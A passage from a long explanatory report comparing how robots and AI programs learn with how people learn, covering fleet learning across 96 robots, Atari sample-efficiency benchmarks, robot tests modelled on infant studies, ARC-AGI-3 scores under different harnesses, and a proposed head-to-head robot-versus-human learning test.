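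Lower-quality substitutes for real data can also be useful if there are enough of them. In one study, fewer than 1,600 simulated samples were as useful as 200 real ones, a ratio of less than eight to one. Nvidia used simulation to generate the equivalent of 6,500 hours of human demonstrations in 11 hours. If the same ratio applied, each hour of computing would be as useful as about 74 hours of real demonstrations. The ratio probably wouldn't hold for tasks that are hard to simulate, such as handling cloth.

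None of these results shows that robot data is unnecessary. Even GEN-1 needed an hour of it, and Pertsch told Davison that human data can't teach the precise details of controlling a robot. Levine's prediction is about future models, which may gain less from substitutes for robot data than today's models do. The companies' positions also match their investments, Generalist's in wearable recorders and Physical Intelligence's in robot demonstrations, so independent comparisons would be useful.

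### Why the hours don't add up to a childhood

A seven-year-old has been awake for about 30,000 hours. GEN-1 trained on roughly 17 times as many, yet the child can do far more. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson's list of things any eight-year-old can manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Generalist reports success mostly on tasks that are shorter or more repetitive than these.

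Much of the recorded data is repetitive. Ambi's 22 years of data cover more than 100 million packages, at about seven seconds each, and a robot learns little from the ten-millionth package that it didn't learn from the first million. Generalist's recordings are much more varied, with nearly 1.9 million scenes in its search tool, but they mostly show what people can do with their hands while wearing or holding a recording device. They leave out much of what a child learns by climbing, falling and being carried.

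A child's experience is also continuous, whereas Generalist trained GEN-1.5 on randomly chosen stretches of recording, and the model's memory covers only the last 30 seconds. A child who leaves a wet towel on the floor in the evening finds it there the next morning, still damp and starting to smell. A model that receives the evening and the morning as unrelated clips has little chance to learn that one led to the other.

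The people in the recordings also chose what to do and how hard to squeeze, so a policy that copies them never learns from the results of its own movements.

A child also chooses what to try next. On the podcast Automated, Levine used an idea from child psychology, the zone of proximal development, to explain which experiences are useful to a robot. The zone is the set of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but could manage with help. It changes as the learner improves, whereas a recording stays the same. Engineers can select harder recordings as training goes on, but they can only choose from what people happened to do. If nobody held the cup more loosely, the policy can't learn from the data whether it would have slipped.

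## Pooling experience across many robots

A robot that acts for itself can find out whether a cup slips when it loosens its grip. In fleet learning, many robots pool their experience to update one shared policy, so a discovery by one can improve all the others. People can't pool experience this way. A surgeon can describe a thousand operations and guide a student's hands, but the student still has to practise.

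### Copies that merge what they learn

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, traces the difference to hardware. If a computer's knowledge depends on the quirks of its own physical parts, as a brain's does, the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger machine can only learn to mimic the older one's outputs, and Hinton calls this kind of education "slow and painful". Digital networks can run as identical copies on different machines. Thousands of copies can each study different data, then share what they learned by averaging the changes to their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

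new weights = old weights + average of the changes worked out by each copy

If every copy starts from the same weights and takes one small training step on an equal amount of data, averaging the copies' new weights gives the same result as training a single copy for one step on all the data.

According to *Hinton*, the published notes on one of his lectures, a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a large model exchange trillions of bits each time they synchronise. At one sentence every five seconds, a person would need to talk non-stop for about 1,600 years to pass on a trillion bits.

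That comparison exaggerates the gap in useful knowledge. Much of a weight update may be noise or repetition, while a listener can learn a great deal from a short sentence because they already know so much. Hinton's argument is more convincing for physical skills, which are hard to put into words. Nobody can ride a bicycle just from hearing how, but a robot can use a skill as soon as it receives copied weights, if its body is similar enough. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he also said that neural networks could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world.

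OhmyNews' Korean opinion article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* questions whether AI copies learn and share instantly. It argues that today's chatbots don't learn from conversations as they happen, because developers do most of the training before releasing a new version. It adds that two copies may adjust the same model weight in opposite directions, and that different chips rarely produce exactly the same results.

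Rounding differences between chips matter little, since training tolerates much larger errors. Conflicting weight changes are a more serious problem. If training on one copy's data would raise a weight by 0.03 and training on another's would lower it by 0.01, averaging the changes raises it by 0.01. That works if both copies face the same task. If they need different behaviour, the average may suit neither, unless the policy can distinguish their situations. Robots have now learned while in use within a single working day.

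### How 96 robots trained one policy

*Learning from Fleet Experience* comes from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the company Infinigence AI. It introduces Collective Experience Learning (CEL), in which each robot sends its camera images to shared servers, which send back short sequences of movements. After each attempt, the robot also sends a complete recording. The servers use the recordings from all the robots to train one policy, whereas the robots in Hinton's picture learn separately.

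CEL first fine-tunes an existing vision-language-action model on human demonstrations of each task. Operators then watch the robots and take over when something goes wrong, and the policy learns from these corrections. This raised the average success rate across five tasks from 36.3 to 81.0 percent.

After that, the robots practised without demonstrations or corrections. An operator marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Recordings of successful attempts went into a shared store. When a robot failed, the system took a clip of up to three seconds from its recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped, and searched the store for similar moments. It compared images and joint positions, and allowed for successful robots that had moved more slowly.

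When a robot lets the lid of a phone box topple over, for example, the system finds about ten recordings in which robots reached a similar point and placed the lid correctly. It extends each matching stretch by a second at both ends, then trains the policy on these stretches more often. The system never trains the policy to copy the failed movements, whereas RECAP also learns from poor actions by tagging them. Each new search reduces the extra weight on earlier matches by 12 percent, so the extra weight from one failure halves after five or six more searches.

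Concentrating on failures makes sense for long tasks, because one bad step ruins the whole attempt:

chance of success = (1 − failure rate of step 1) × (1 − failure rate of step 2) × …

Packaging a phone takes ten steps. If all were equally difficult, a success rate of 79.2 percent would mean each step failed 2.3 percent of the time. In practice, some steps are much harder than others. The researchers analysed a simplified model in which training on one step doesn't affect the rest. In this model, the benefit of a little extra training on a step grows with the square of its failure rate, so it helps 100 times as much on a step that fails 10 percent of the time as on one that fails 1 percent.

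The search made a large difference. With 16 robots, the full method raised success at phone packaging from 79.2 to 86.7 percent. When the researchers trained on all the stored successes equally, the rate fell to 64.2 percent. According to their mathematical analysis, copying successes should help even without the search, but the analysis covers only one very small update. Over a day of training, a policy that only copied its own successes got worse.

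The robots performed best when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, or roughly every 20 minutes if a run used all 10,000 planned steps. Updating five times as often cut the success rate to 75 percent, possibly because the robots gathered too little experience with each version. Waiting three times as long between updates cut it to 80 percent.

### What the robots gained

The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The last column of the table shows how often six people succeeded when they steered the robots remotely.

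| Task | Before fleet practice | After, smallest fleet | After, largest fleet | People steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) | 83.3% |
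| Packaging a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) | 75.0% |

On every task, practice with the smallest fleet left the policy worse than before. The declines for flowers and T-shirts could be due to chance, but those for charging and packaging phones are too large for that. The researchers suggest that a small fleet's successes may not cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails. Pooling therefore did more than speed up learning, since a few robots practicing for the same number of hours each did not improve the policy.

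The comparison with people is a weak measure of human skill because the operators had to work through a robot's arms and grippers. Their results also varied widely. When packaging phones, one operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others succeeded in 19 each.

The phone packaging task shows most clearly what extra robots add. Each robot practised for about the same time regardless of fleet size, so the robot-hours below are estimates based on the 96-robot run, including pauses between attempts.

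| Robots | Robot-hours | Success | Failures in 120 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 55 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 110 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 220 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 440 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 660 | 98.3% | 2 |

Going from 4 robots to 8 prevented 24 failures, while going from 32 to 64 prevented only 3, so the absolute gains shrank quickly. But each doubling still cut failures by roughly a third to a half, which matters to a factory that wants very few mistakes. The final improvement, from 6 failures to 2, could easily be luck.

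The results come from the team that developed the method. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) points out that nobody has replicated them independently.

### The people behind the fleet

The 96-robot run lasted from morning until early evening, with an hour's break for the operators' lunch. The robots made 9,834 attempts, or about one every two and a half seconds across the fleet. After each attempt, a person had to judge the result and reset the scene. On average, only 65 robots were moving at once. Hardware and software faults caused little of the idle time, and resets probably caused much of it.

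The robots also worked at different speeds, completing between 45 and 222 attempts each. CEL lets each robot continue without waiting for the others. The researchers estimated that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every robot had waited for the slowest one before each update.

CEL reduces the need for skilled human help but uses much more robot time. A single robot trained with RLT, which uses reinforcement learning and human corrections, started from the same phone-packaging policy and reached 85 percent success after about 40 attempts. People controlled it for about 40 percent of the recorded time. Sixteen CEL robots reached 86.7 percent, but they would have made around 1,600 attempts if they worked at the average pace of the large fleet. The difference in success is too small to show which method works better. CEL may still be the better choice when skilled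 operators are scarce and robots are plentiful.

The tasks were narrow. The T-shirt, for example, started flat on a table. Each robot had to follow a prescribed sequence, and skipping a step counted as a failure even if the result looked right. Each task had its own policy, so experience packaging phones did not improve the robots that assembled stools.

Other fleet-learning systems use people differently. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes two more from 2026, SOP and LWD, which also update a shared policy as robots work. SOP distributes new policies while the robots continue to operate, and LWD begins with reinforcement learning on stored data before learning from new attempts. Both use human interventions as well as the robots' own attempts. The CEL team didn't test its method against either, so it isn't clear which learns faster. An earlier system by Ghasemipour and colleagues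 reduces the need for the human judgement that CEL relies on. It predicts how many steps remain in a task and uses the predictions to reward progress and detect success, though a person may still have to reset the task, for example by putting the phone back on the table.

### A waking lifetime every day

A large enough fleet can record a waking lifetime of hours in a day:

467,000 hours ÷ 24 hours per robot = about 19,500 robots

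Over a year, that would be 365 lifetimes, assuming every robot works without a break. If they were active for the same share of the time as in the 96-robot run, the fleet would need about 28,700 robots.

Working fleets have been much smaller. Goldberg says Ambi Robotics' package sorters gathered 22 years of data in four years, which is equivalent to between five and six machines running continuously. Musk's plan for 10,000 to 20,000 practising Optimus robots would yield between half and one waking lifetime of experience a day at full use, but the fleet is still an ambition, and the hours would have to produce useful skills. Le Fil Robotique names Figure, Tesla and Physical Intelligence among the companies betting on fleet learning, though a company's bet is weaker evidence than a measured improvement. Even CEL's 96 robots worked at a single collection site and not for customers.

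Moving that much data would also be difficult. A phone-packaging recording is 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. Each robot therefore produced about 53 megabits a second, and the whole fleet produced about 5 gigabits a second, well within its connection's capacity of 30 gigabits a second. A fleet of 19,500 would need about 34 such connections. Sending only weight changes or unusual moments might take less capacity, but the robots or a nearby computer would have to decide what was worth learning.

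### Why the hours overlap

The 96-robot run took about 660 robot-hours, or about six weeks of a person's waking hours. All the robots practised the same task, so the run produced only one skill.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much similarity can reduce the value of a large sample:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

N is the number of robots and r is the correlation between their experiences. If r is 0, every robot contributes independent information. If r is only 0.01, 19,500 robots provide as much independent information as about 100, and adding more robots hardly helps. The formula is exact only for estimating an average, and nobody has measured r for a robot fleet, but the same problem arises in learning. A thousand robots in identical kitchens learn much less about kitchens than a thousand robots in different homes.

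Even varied experience becomes less useful as a policy improves. If the failure rate at phone packaging kept halving with every doubling of practice, reducing it from 1.7 percent to 0.1 percent would take about 10,600 robot-hours, or 2 percent of a waking lifetime. A fleet of 19,500 robots could gather those hours in about half an hour, and another day of packing the same phone would then add almost nothing. The fleet would need new tasks, and people would have to set them up and judge the results.

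Adding robots can also create more work than people can keep up with. When CEL's operators were still correcting mistakes, training with 8 robots produced an 80 percent success rate on stool assembly, but training with 16 produced 63.3 percent. The researchers suggest that the operators may not have been able to supervise 16 robots well, although the recordings may also have differed in other ways.

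For this reason, Nie and colleagues propose measuring reusable experience instead of counting attempts. Each stored attempt gets a score from 0 to 1, based partly on how reliable it is, what new situations it covers and whether the robot can find and use it again. The total, X, then predicts future mistakes:

error on related tasks = lowest possible error + A × X^(−α)

A and α are constants. This is a power law like Generalist's, but it counts only reusable experience instead of all the data and includes an error that no amount of experience removes. Ten thousand attempts scoring 0.01 each would be worth no more than 100 attempts scoring 1 each. This is still a hypothesis, and its usefulness depends on whether researchers can score experience before they know what later tasks will require. But it explains how two fleets could log the same number of hours and learn very different amounts.

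### Identical weights in different bodies

Robots can run exact copies of the same weights, but their motors, gears and cables differ, so Hinton's point about knowledge that depends on the quirks of one machine partly applies to them too. In the 96-robot run, robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most attempts while robots 6 and 7 failed in most, although all were the same model and shared a policy. Differences in the robots themselves, their surroundings or the versions of the policy they used could explain this.

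Training a policy on just one robot could make it perform much worse on others. A stool-assembly policy succeeded in 63.3 percent of tests before operators began correcting its mistakes. After training with corrections on a single robot, its success rate on the two test robots was 1.7 percent. The researchers think the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Training on a varied fleet helped prevent this. A policy trained on 96 robots packaged phones successfully in 59 of 60 attempts on each test robot.

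Sharing experience between different types of robot is harder. Zhang and Deng explain that most policies specify where a robot should move, while a separate controller sets how much force it uses. Suppose a policy aims 2 millimetres beyond the surface of an egg. A controller that adds 1 newton of force per millimetre presses with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. One that adds 20 newtons per millimetre presses with 40, which could easily crack the shell. Because the same movement command can produce such different forces, it has to be adjusted for each type of robot, even when the task is the same.

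Domain randomisation can help a policy cope with different controllers. Engineers can also record movements as changes from the current position, which are easier to share between robots than fixed positions. But if a gripper slips, later movements start from the wrong place. The CEL policy controls seven joints in each arm, so it couldn't directly control an arm with six. Training on many kinds of simulated robot has helped walking policies control unfamiliar bodies. CEL's strong results on unseen robots show transfer only between robots of the same model.

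### Learning without overwriting

Robots must also retain what they learn from varied and useful experience. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so changing them to improve one skill can damage another. Severe loss of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting. Nie and colleagues call the result a "retraining tax", because fixing a problem with one unfamiliar bowl means collecting data, retraining and checking everything the policy could do before. Zhang and Deng contrast this with people, whose brains consolidate skills during rest and sleep so that later learning interferes with them less.

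CEL doesn't show whether a fleet can avoid forgetting, because it trained a separate policy for each task and didn't test whether the phone-packaging policy could still do anything else. The collapse at stool assembly after training on one robot shows that a narrow update can badly damage even the task it is meant to improve. CEL also discards old recordings. In the 96-robot run, its store had room for roughly 2,400 successful phone-packaging attempts, about a quarter as many as the robots made in total. That is enough for one task in one day, but a fleet that ran for years and kept only recent experience would have little protection against losing older skills.

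One way to avoid overwriting old skills is to keep old recordings and train on them alongside new ones. At the speed Generalist reported for GEN-0, its computers could process one hour of practice for each of 10,000 skills in about four hours. Nie and colleagues instead leave the network unchanged, but their system then depends on what the original model can perceive and plan. No one has yet shown that either approach can preserve thousands of physical skills across a working fleet.

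Checking for forgetting could take longer than preventing it. If each of the 10,000 skills needed 120 trials of three minutes, a full check would take 60,000 robot-hours, or about a month for 96 robots working 20 hours a day. Testing a sample of skills would be faster, but it could miss the loss of a skill, which the next update would spread to every robot.

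## Tests that compare robot and human learning directly

The people who steered AgiBot's robots set a performance standard, but nobody recorded how long they took to reach it. Human learning curves are easier to find for video games, because a person and a program can both start as beginners and the computer records their scores.

### Fifteen minutes against 920 hours

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited people online to play one of four Atari games they had never tried. Frostbite had 71 players, Venture 18, and Amidar and Stargunner 19 each. The researchers told the players which keys to use and left them to work out the rest over at least 15 minutes of play. They compared the players with a version of DQN, a reinforcement learning program that learns the value of each action from the screen and the score. They chose two games that people play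 better than the fully trained program (Frostbite and Venture) and two that the program plays better (Amidar and Stargunner).

People beat random play within the first minute. In every game, they passed the scores the program had reached after 46 and 115 hours within a few minutes. Within 15 minutes, they had matched an expert in three of the games and were getting close in Amidar. In Frostbite and Venture, they had also beaten the score the program had reached after 920 hours, which is 3,680 times as long as 15 minutes.

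The curves somewhat overstate the players' skill because each point shows the best score a player had achieved so far, so one lucky game raises the curve permanently. The expert's score, by contrast, is an average over 20 games. Luck might explain why beginners seemed to catch up with an expert so soon, but it can't explain why the program needed hundreds of hours.

### Two hours of practice on each side

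Some programs have played for even longer. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calculates that 100 billion frames of training equal 52.7 years of continuous play. That is about 462,000 hours, roughly as long as a person is awake in a lifetime.

The Atari 100k benchmark rules this out by allowing only 100,000 steps of practice in each of 26 games. A step lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the total is 111 minutes. DeepMind's professional games tester had practised each game for about as long before the company recorded the human scores. Researchers put all the games on one scale:

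human-normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (tester − random play)

A program that plays at random scores 0, and one that matches the tester scores 1.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that a program called EfficientZero was the first to beat the human tester on both mean and median score. The program learned a model of each game and used it to look ahead before choosing a move. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues reached a similar level with a program called BBF, which does not use such a model.

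BBF learns more from each step by training on it repeatedly. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF makes eight updates per step, or 800,000 in two hours of play. A network trained this many times on so little data tends to rely too heavily on its early experience, so BBF partly erases its network every 40,000 updates, about 20 times in all, and lets it relearn from stored play. Its network is also much larger than DQN's. After two hours of play, BBF performs about as well as DQN does after 256 hours.

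Heavy reuse of experience has other side effects. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a loop that starts when an action earns a point. Training raises the value of that action, and because the next screen looks nearly the same, it also raises the value of repeating the action there. The higher second value then feeds back into the first. If nothing interrupts the loop, the estimate climbs towards

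reward ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a single point ends up looking as if it were worth 100. The proposed fix is simple. When the program works out the value of an action that has just earned a reward, it may not assume that the same action comes next.

| Program | Mean score | Median score | Games above the tester, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero (2021) | 1.90 | 1.16 | 14 |
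| BBF (2023) | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 |
| Method with the fix above (2026) | 1.80 | 1.05 | 14 |

BBF has the highest mean but beats the tester in the fewest games, because huge scores in a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, raise its mean. The 2026 method beats the tester in no more games than EfficientZero did five years earlier. More computing power helps a little. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, which raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. Both scores are averages over the middle half of all runs, and both programs made only two updates per step to save time. Making one network as large as the five combined lowered the score to 0.72.

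On average, programs can match the tester after the same amount of practice. But the tester is one person, the same expert whose scores beginners matched within 15 minutes in three of the games Tsividis and colleagues studied. Even if luck helped some of those beginners, many people would probably need less than two hours of practice to reach this "human level" in some games.

Programs in these tests usually learn one game at a time, starting from an untrained network. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports that a single model covering all the benchmark's games scored 110.4 percent of the tester's level. If that figure is a mean, a few easy games may account for much of it.

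### A game that doesn't wait

A simulated Atari game normally pauses until the program has chosen its next move. Javed, Modayil and colleagues removed this pause in *Physical Atari* (2026). They built a robot that uses three motors to move a real joystick and press the button, while a camera films the game on a small screen. The set-up costs less than $1,000. The game runs at 60 frames a second whether or not the robot is ready, and the robot learns from this single stream of experience as it plays.

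The joystick responds about 165 milliseconds after a picture appears on the screen, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. This delay is similar to a person's reaction time and lasts about ten frames. The learning program receives a record of its recent actions along with the picture, because some of them may not have taken effect yet.

The robot practised Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo for five and a half hours each. The researchers ran each practice session four or five times, for a total of about 145 hours, and never had to step in. The robot improved at all six games. In Pong, the plotted results run from a net loss of about 23 points a minute to a net gain of about 11.

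Those results don't show whether the robot learned faster or slower than a person, because the researchers measured no human baseline. The tester's scores are hard to use instead, since the robot's screen signals every reward as plus or minus one, however many points the game awards, and the researchers report the average reward per step. The robot also had about three times as much practice per game as Atari 100k allows.

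The most useful result for robotics came from testing the policies on a second, identically built robot. After six hours of learning on the first robot, the policies did worse on the second in all six games. The drop was largest where timing mattered most. In Pong, the second robot moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. When the policies for Pong and Kangaroo continued learning on the new robot, they improved again. Nobody has timed how quickly a person adjusts to a second joystick of the same make, but it would probably take only a game or two.

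The delay also means that a high score on Atari 100k may not carry over to a physical robot. Keen Technologies, the company behind the joystick robot, notes in *Research Directions* that the best programs from simulation perform poorly with an added delay. It still considers human-level play on the physical system feasible.

### A robot in the infant laboratory

In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) applied developmental psychologists' tests of learning to a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. The team included Karen Adolph, who counted toddlers' steps and falls. For years, researchers in her field have tested infants on adjustable slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges. New walkers go straight over the edge, and an experimenter has to catch them. After several months of ordinary walking, infants slow down and shorten their steps before they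 reach the obstacle, even though they have never met one like it.

Every version of Cassie's controller began with the same policy for walking on flat ground, which couldn't see the terrain. The researchers then added a network that could see the height of the ground up to 1.5 metres ahead, and trained it in one of four ways:

| Training | Terrain | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flat ground, hills, ridges, blocks and stairs | 110,000 |
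| Several test obstacles | Slopes, drop-offs, gaps and bridges | 110,000 |
| Combined | All of the above | 110,000 |
| Single obstacle | Only the obstacle used in the test | 20,000 |

The tests covered 101 levels of difficulty, from a flat path to a vertical slope, or from a bridge 1 metre wide to one 2 centimetres wide. With 50 trials at each level, Cassie faced each type of obstacle 5,050 times. Infants manage a few dozen trials before they get tired or fussy, and they often learn during the test.

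Cassie did best on each obstacle when it had trained only on that obstacle. On bridges, it succeeded in less than 78 percent of trials after any other form of training, even at the easiest level. The controller trained on all four obstacles did worse even though it had more practice on each one, about 27,500 rounds compared with 20,000 in the single-obstacle training. Training on slopes apparently didn't help on bridges and may have hurt performance there.

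This seems to conflict with the soccer experiment of Ossmy and colleagues, in which the most varied walking paths produced the best team. But varied walking resembled the movement in a soccer match, whereas each of Cassie's tests involved one obstacle, and training on that obstacle was the best preparation. Crowley and colleagues also suggest that varied training might need longer runs or a larger network before it helps.

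Cassie showed little sign of slowing down before obstacles. Its speed over the last two steps was about 0.83 metres a second at the easiest level and 0.76 at medium difficulty. But it did plan where to put its feet. Before higher drop-offs, for example, it placed its last step about 8 centimetres from the edge instead of 15, which shortens the step down.

The lack of slowing is weak evidence that robots can't learn to plan ahead, because the researchers had commanded Cassie to walk at a fixed speed and reduced its reward whenever it deviated. A toddler penalised for hesitating at the top of a slope might not slow down either. The failure to generalise is harder to dismiss, because Cassie did worse even after rewarded practice on all four obstacles than after practice on one.

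In some respects, Cassie outperformed any infant. It jumped down high drop-offs and recovered from near falls, although a real Cassie would have needed repairs afterwards. The researchers still conclude that an 18-month-old is far more adaptable, since infants also find new ways across, or refuse to go when an obstacle is impossible. They suspect that infants learn how to gather the information they need for the next step, not just which steps work. The experiment can't confirm this. The infants' results came from earlier studies, and nobody matched the robot and the infants for amount of practice.

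### Counting moves instead of hours

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) compares learners by counting how many actions each needs to master original puzzle games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as a picture of a key, and rely only on ideas that the designers consider basic to all people, including solid objects, symmetry and gravity. The designers also checked that random play couldn't get through any level after the first, even with a million moves.

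About 500 members of the public played the games to set the human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. As *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) explains, a program that clears a level is scored by a squared ratio:

level score = (human actions ÷ program's actions)²

A program that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so computing time between moves doesn't affect the score.

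In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the software that connected it to the games, known as a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on games that the organisers keep from general release:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
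|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ in how much earlier information they keep available to the model. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can keep working from them. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting.

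OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness.

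ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The other harness seems fairer for a comparison with people, because a person remembers what they were thinking a minute ago without writing it down. With that harness, Astra at the maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

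This is the clearest case so far of a machine needing less experience than people to master something unfamiliar. But the best run was expensive, at about $340 per game, based on the 55 games *Schema* (2026) reports for that set. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

The result is also weak evidence about robots. The games follow fixed rules and do not change between moves. If a robot paused to reason while a glass slid off a tray, the glass would fall, and a count of the robot's actions would not show the mistake. In *AtariBench* (2026), which uses fast-moving Atari games, programs trained on a particular game outranked general vision-language models in 14 of 16 games.

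### What each side brings to the test

Every adult brings prior knowledge to a new game. Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in Frostbite to test how much recognising objects helps. In their first game, 63 people who played the blurred version averaged 417 points, compared with 356 for the normal version, a difference that could easily be chance. Recognising a bird doesn't help much in Frostbite, where birds push the player around.

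That finding looks very different from the result of Dubey and colleagues, who slowed players down greatly by disguising the objects. But the blurred version of Frostbite left the water, ice floes and igloos easy to recognise, so players could still see where to stand and what might drown them. Dubey's team had disguised clues of that kind too. Tsividis and colleagues also compared only scores in the first game, when most players were doing badly anyway. Together, the experiments suggest that knowing which objects support or kill the player matters much more than knowing what the objects are called.

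Help from other people also makes a large difference. Players who first read Frostbite's original manual averaged 1,848 points in their opening game, and those who watched a competent player for 86 seconds averaged 1,144. Without help, people needed about five minutes of play to reach roughly 1,000 points. Part of people's speed therefore comes from using what someone else has already worked out. DQN can't read a manual, but a robot with a language model can now use some of this kind of help.

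Pretraining causes the reverse problem, because a machine may have already seen something very like the test. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of its puzzles, the model's reasoning used the right colour for each numbered cell although the prompt never gave the code, probably because its training had included many such puzzles. The newer games are more original, but Astra had still had a vast amount of other training. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* describes a system that learns each game's mechanics as it plays. Using its learned model raised its score by only 0.31 points out of 100 compared with exploration alone. This suggests that Astra's quick learning depended heavily on what it had learned beforehand.

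In *On Sample Efficiency in Artificial and Biological Agents*, Prinster (2019) proposed giving people and machines an initial stage of learning before the measured tasks begin. This can equalize their knowledge of the test's controls and objects, but it can't remove an adult's decades of experience handling things, so a fair report has to state what each side started with.

Equal practice can also mean either equal time or equal attempts. Suppose a person folds a shirt in 30 seconds and a robot takes 90. In an hour of practice, the person gets 120 attempts and the robot gets 40. If they get equal attempts instead, the robot practices for three times as long. Someone deciding whether to buy the robot cares about hours, while a researcher comparing learning algorithms may prefer attempts. Neither measure includes the computation between attempts, which can be very large, as with BBF's 800,000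 updates.

The breadth of a test matters at least as much. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a much broader test proposed by Julian Togelius and colleagues at New York University. A program would have to win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. According to the article, one curiosity-driven program needed about 37 hours to finish a game, whereas people usually work out even new games in under 10 hours.

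Togelius and colleagues also wrote that a language model playing an unfamiliar game faces "almost certain failure". Astra's results show that this no longer holds for short puzzle games that wait for the player to move. Commercial games are longer and more open-ended, and many don't wait, so the broader challenge remains open.

### A test that would settle the robot question

None of these studies times a physical robot and a group of people learning the same new skills from a stated starting point. A convincing test could use 40 short tasks with specially made objects, such as unfamiliar latches, clips and folding cartons. The organisers would keep the tasks secret until the robot's developers had frozen its policy and declared its pretraining, including hours of recorded human work.

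Two groups of adults should take part. One would use their own hands, which is the comparison that matters to an employer. The other would control the same model of robot while watching through its cameras, after practising the controls on a separate task until they stopped improving. The second group's results would show how much of any difference between the robot and people comes from clumsy grippers and delays, and how much comes from learning. A group of eight-year-olds would help to show how much the adults' extra years of experience improve their performance.

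The human participants and the robot would get the same written instruction and one demonstration. They would then practise each task until they succeeded ten times in a row or three hours had passed. Practice time would include resets, repairs and computation. The organisers would separately report any hours people spent correcting the robot or labelling its attempts, because a robot that needs constant human help saves people little time.

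Each task should end with 20 scored attempts, because ten successes in a row can be luck. Half of the attempts should use an object of a different size or stiffness. Forty tasks would give 800 attempts. If the attempts were independent, chance would shift the overall success rate by no more than about 3.5 percentage points either way in 95 percent of such tests. A second robot of the same model should repeat the scored attempts with the same policy, because the joystick experiment showed how much can go wrong between supposedly identical machines.

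The tasks should come one after another, in an order that varies between participants, and the robot should keep a single policy throughout. Keen Technologies has proposed a similar test for Atari, in which a program plays three rounds of the same eight games in sequence without being told which game it is playing. Only the last round counts, so a program that forgets the first game while learning the eighth loses points. An unannounced second round in the robot test would measure forgetting in the same way.

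The most important result for the comparison with a lifetime would be how practice time changes from the first task to the last. If a person needs half an hour for every task, a robot that always takes two and a half hours will never catch up, however many tasks it learns. A robot that starts at two and a half hours but needs 5 percent less time for each new task will learn faster than the person from about the 33rd task.

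## Forecasts based on a human lifetime of learning

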